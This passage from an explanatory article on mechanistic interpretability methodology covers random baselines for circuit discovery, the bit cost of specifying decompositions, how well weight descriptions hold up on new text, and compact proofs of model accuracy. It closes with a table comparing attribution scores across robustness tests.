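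If an analyst tries several decompositions and reports the best one, each random decomposition it is compared with should also be the best of that many tries. A decomposition that is no better than random has a 1 in 101 chance of beating 100 random ones. But if the analyst picked it as the best of 50 such decompositions, the chance is 1 in 3.

Random circuits can also be too easy to beat. All 75 circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size, but the edges in a random set did not have to connect to one another. Drori's comparison is stronger because it runs the full search on a nonsense task, for which the model should have no mechanism.

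The percentage of parts kept can mislead because it doesn't reflect how many bits are needed to specify which parts those are. If one analyst keeps 10 of 1,000 parts and another keeps 1,000 of 100,000, both keep 1%, but specifying the parts takes about 78 bits in the first case and about 8,100 in the second. Gao and colleagues similarly note that when sparse models have the same number of nonzero weights, a larger model needs more bits to specify where those weights are.

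A description that uses learned parts should also include the numbers that define them. In the four-layer network from the parameter decomposition experiments, someone who already has the weights needs only 14 bits to identify one of the 12,288 neurons. A learned rank-one part of an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers, or about 61,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Such parts may still be worth the extra bits, but a simple count of parts leaves them out.

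To report a range, the analyst must first decide which decompositions to allow. One rule might be that the parts add up to the original weights, fit within a fixed number of bits and reproduce the output to a stated accuracy. The best run isn't enough, because the circuits from Drori's 77 successful searches all did well on the original sentences but behaved very differently on new ones. Repeated searches can also improve the result. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, resample the data to find edges with consistent scores. This was one of three changes that together gave more faithful circuits.

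### What new data does to a score

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim provide a good example of fixing choices before scoring. Their parts are single weights, so they don't search over decompositions. They do search over descriptions of when a weight matters, keeping the best of 100 written by a language model. They reject any description that applies to more than half of all positions, because one that applied everywhere would get a perfect score without explaining anything.

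They then tested the chosen descriptions on new text. The table gives the percentage of weights that passed at each stage.

| Model | Original text | New text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

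The sparse code model had about three times as many interpretable weights as Pythia-70m on the original text, and nearly 40 times as many under the strictest test. Most of the apparent successes in the dense models came from the search and from the particular sample of text. In the sparse models, roughly 85% to 90% of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

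Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the percentages by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The order is therefore safer to report than any single percentage.

### Proofs that a poor decomposition cannot falsify

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, in which a poor choice of parts can weaken a result but can't make it false. The paper proves statements of the form "this model's accuracy is at least b". A program computes b from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with that architecture. The paper measures the proof's length by the number of operations the program needs.

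"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Shorter proofs divide the model into parts and use an explanation of what each part does. Where the explanation is incomplete, the proof assumes the values that would lower accuracy most, which amounts to a worst-case ablation.

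| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Split the model into three paths | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Bound more of the computation separately | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| The same, with a poorer division of the sums | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Approximate the direct path using only SVD | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |

All five bounds hold for the same models. The third and fourth differ only in how they divide certain sums into parts, but that choice can change how tight a bound is. Suppose one part contributes 5 in case A and 0 in case B, and another contributes within 0.1 of −5 in case A and within 0.1 of 0 in case B. Their true total is never below −0.1. But if the proof takes the worst value of each part separately, it combines 0 from case B with −5.1 from case A and gets a lower bound of −5.1.

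Moving the second part's average for each case into the first part fixes this. The first part becomes 0 in both cases, and the second keeps only the variation of 0.1, so the proof gives the correct limit of −0.1. Large terms that cancel between parts make the bound looser, so the analyst has a reason to avoid them.

An analyst can safely search over decompositions and report the best bound they prove, because each bound is valid by itself. Gross and colleagues, for example, tried 102 proof strategies. But the analyst also has to report the proof's length, because a long proof that checks every input gives the tightest bound without explaining how the model works.

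A bound can be loose even when the explanation is correct. In these models, the matrix that determines attention between tokens is almost exactly rank one, with a largest singular value about 620 times the next. Yet when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrix's factors separately, the worst-case errors compounded and made the bound useless. They expect this problem to get worse in deeper networks. The guarantee also covers only the stated performance measure and input distribution, so a bound proved on a narrow distribution may not hold for other inputs.

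### When the choice of parts is legitimate

Some dependence on the choice of parts is reasonable, because every explanation leaves out some detail. Miller and colleagues note that zero ablation is the right choice if the name circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next. Mean ablation is better if the circuit should only explain which name comes next. The two circuits will differ because they explain different parts of the model's behavior.

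Méloux and colleagues discuss a more general defense, that an explanation only has to be good enough to predict or control the network. On this view, having several explanations need not be a problem. For example, physicists use two standard formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

This defense works well for explanations at different levels of detail, but it doesn't resolve the XOR example. Méloux and colleagues fixed the behavior and the level of detail in advance and still found conflicting explanations of how the network computes its answer. The defense also doesn't justify Drori's shortcut circuits, which make wrong predictions when both names have the same gender.

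An analyst who relies on a particular level of detail should therefore disclose what the result depends on. This includes the parts, the reason for choosing them, the unit of size and the number of alternatives tried. For circuits, Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test:

- how finely the analyst divides the model
- whether the test ablates nodes, edges or whole paths
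- what value replaces the original one
- which token positions it affects
- whether it destroys the original signal or restores it
- whether it changes the circuit or everything outside it

The analyst should also disclose the inputs and the measure of performance, and the claim should be no more detailed than the evidence. If repeated searches find the same head but different connections, the analyst can report that the head matters without claiming to have found its unique circuit.

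### How the main scores do on the tests

The table compares the main scores on the three of the seven tests that depend mainly on a score's formula. The other four (random comparisons, size counts, ranges and fixing the parts in advance) check how the analyst used the score, so they apply to every score in the table. The bound from a compact proof is a partial exception because it stays true after any search.

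| Score | Rewrite the weights | Split and merge | Ablate jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed magnitude | Fails | Totals agree only if each entry stays whole and in one part | Not measured |
| Raw gradient length | Fails | Fails | Not measured |
| Part times gradient | Passes for whole matrices | Passes | Accurate only for small changes |
| Path-averaged gradient, starting from zero | Passes for whole matrices | Passes | Total is exact only when all parts go, and can fail with normalization |
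| Shapley value | Passes if the parts keep their functions | Fails | Averages over many combinations |
| Effect of ablating one part | Passes if the part keeps its function | Fails | Misses interactions |
| Adversarial causal importance | Passes if the parts and masks carry over, but a new search may find other parts | Splitting a needed part leaves every piece important | Tests many combinations, but stronger adversaries still find failures |
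| Circuit faithfulness | Passes if the nodes keep their functions | Can change greatly when edges become whole nodes | Usually tests one combination |
| Compact-proof bound | May become looser or tighter, but stays true | May become looser or tighter, but stays true | Covers the worst case |
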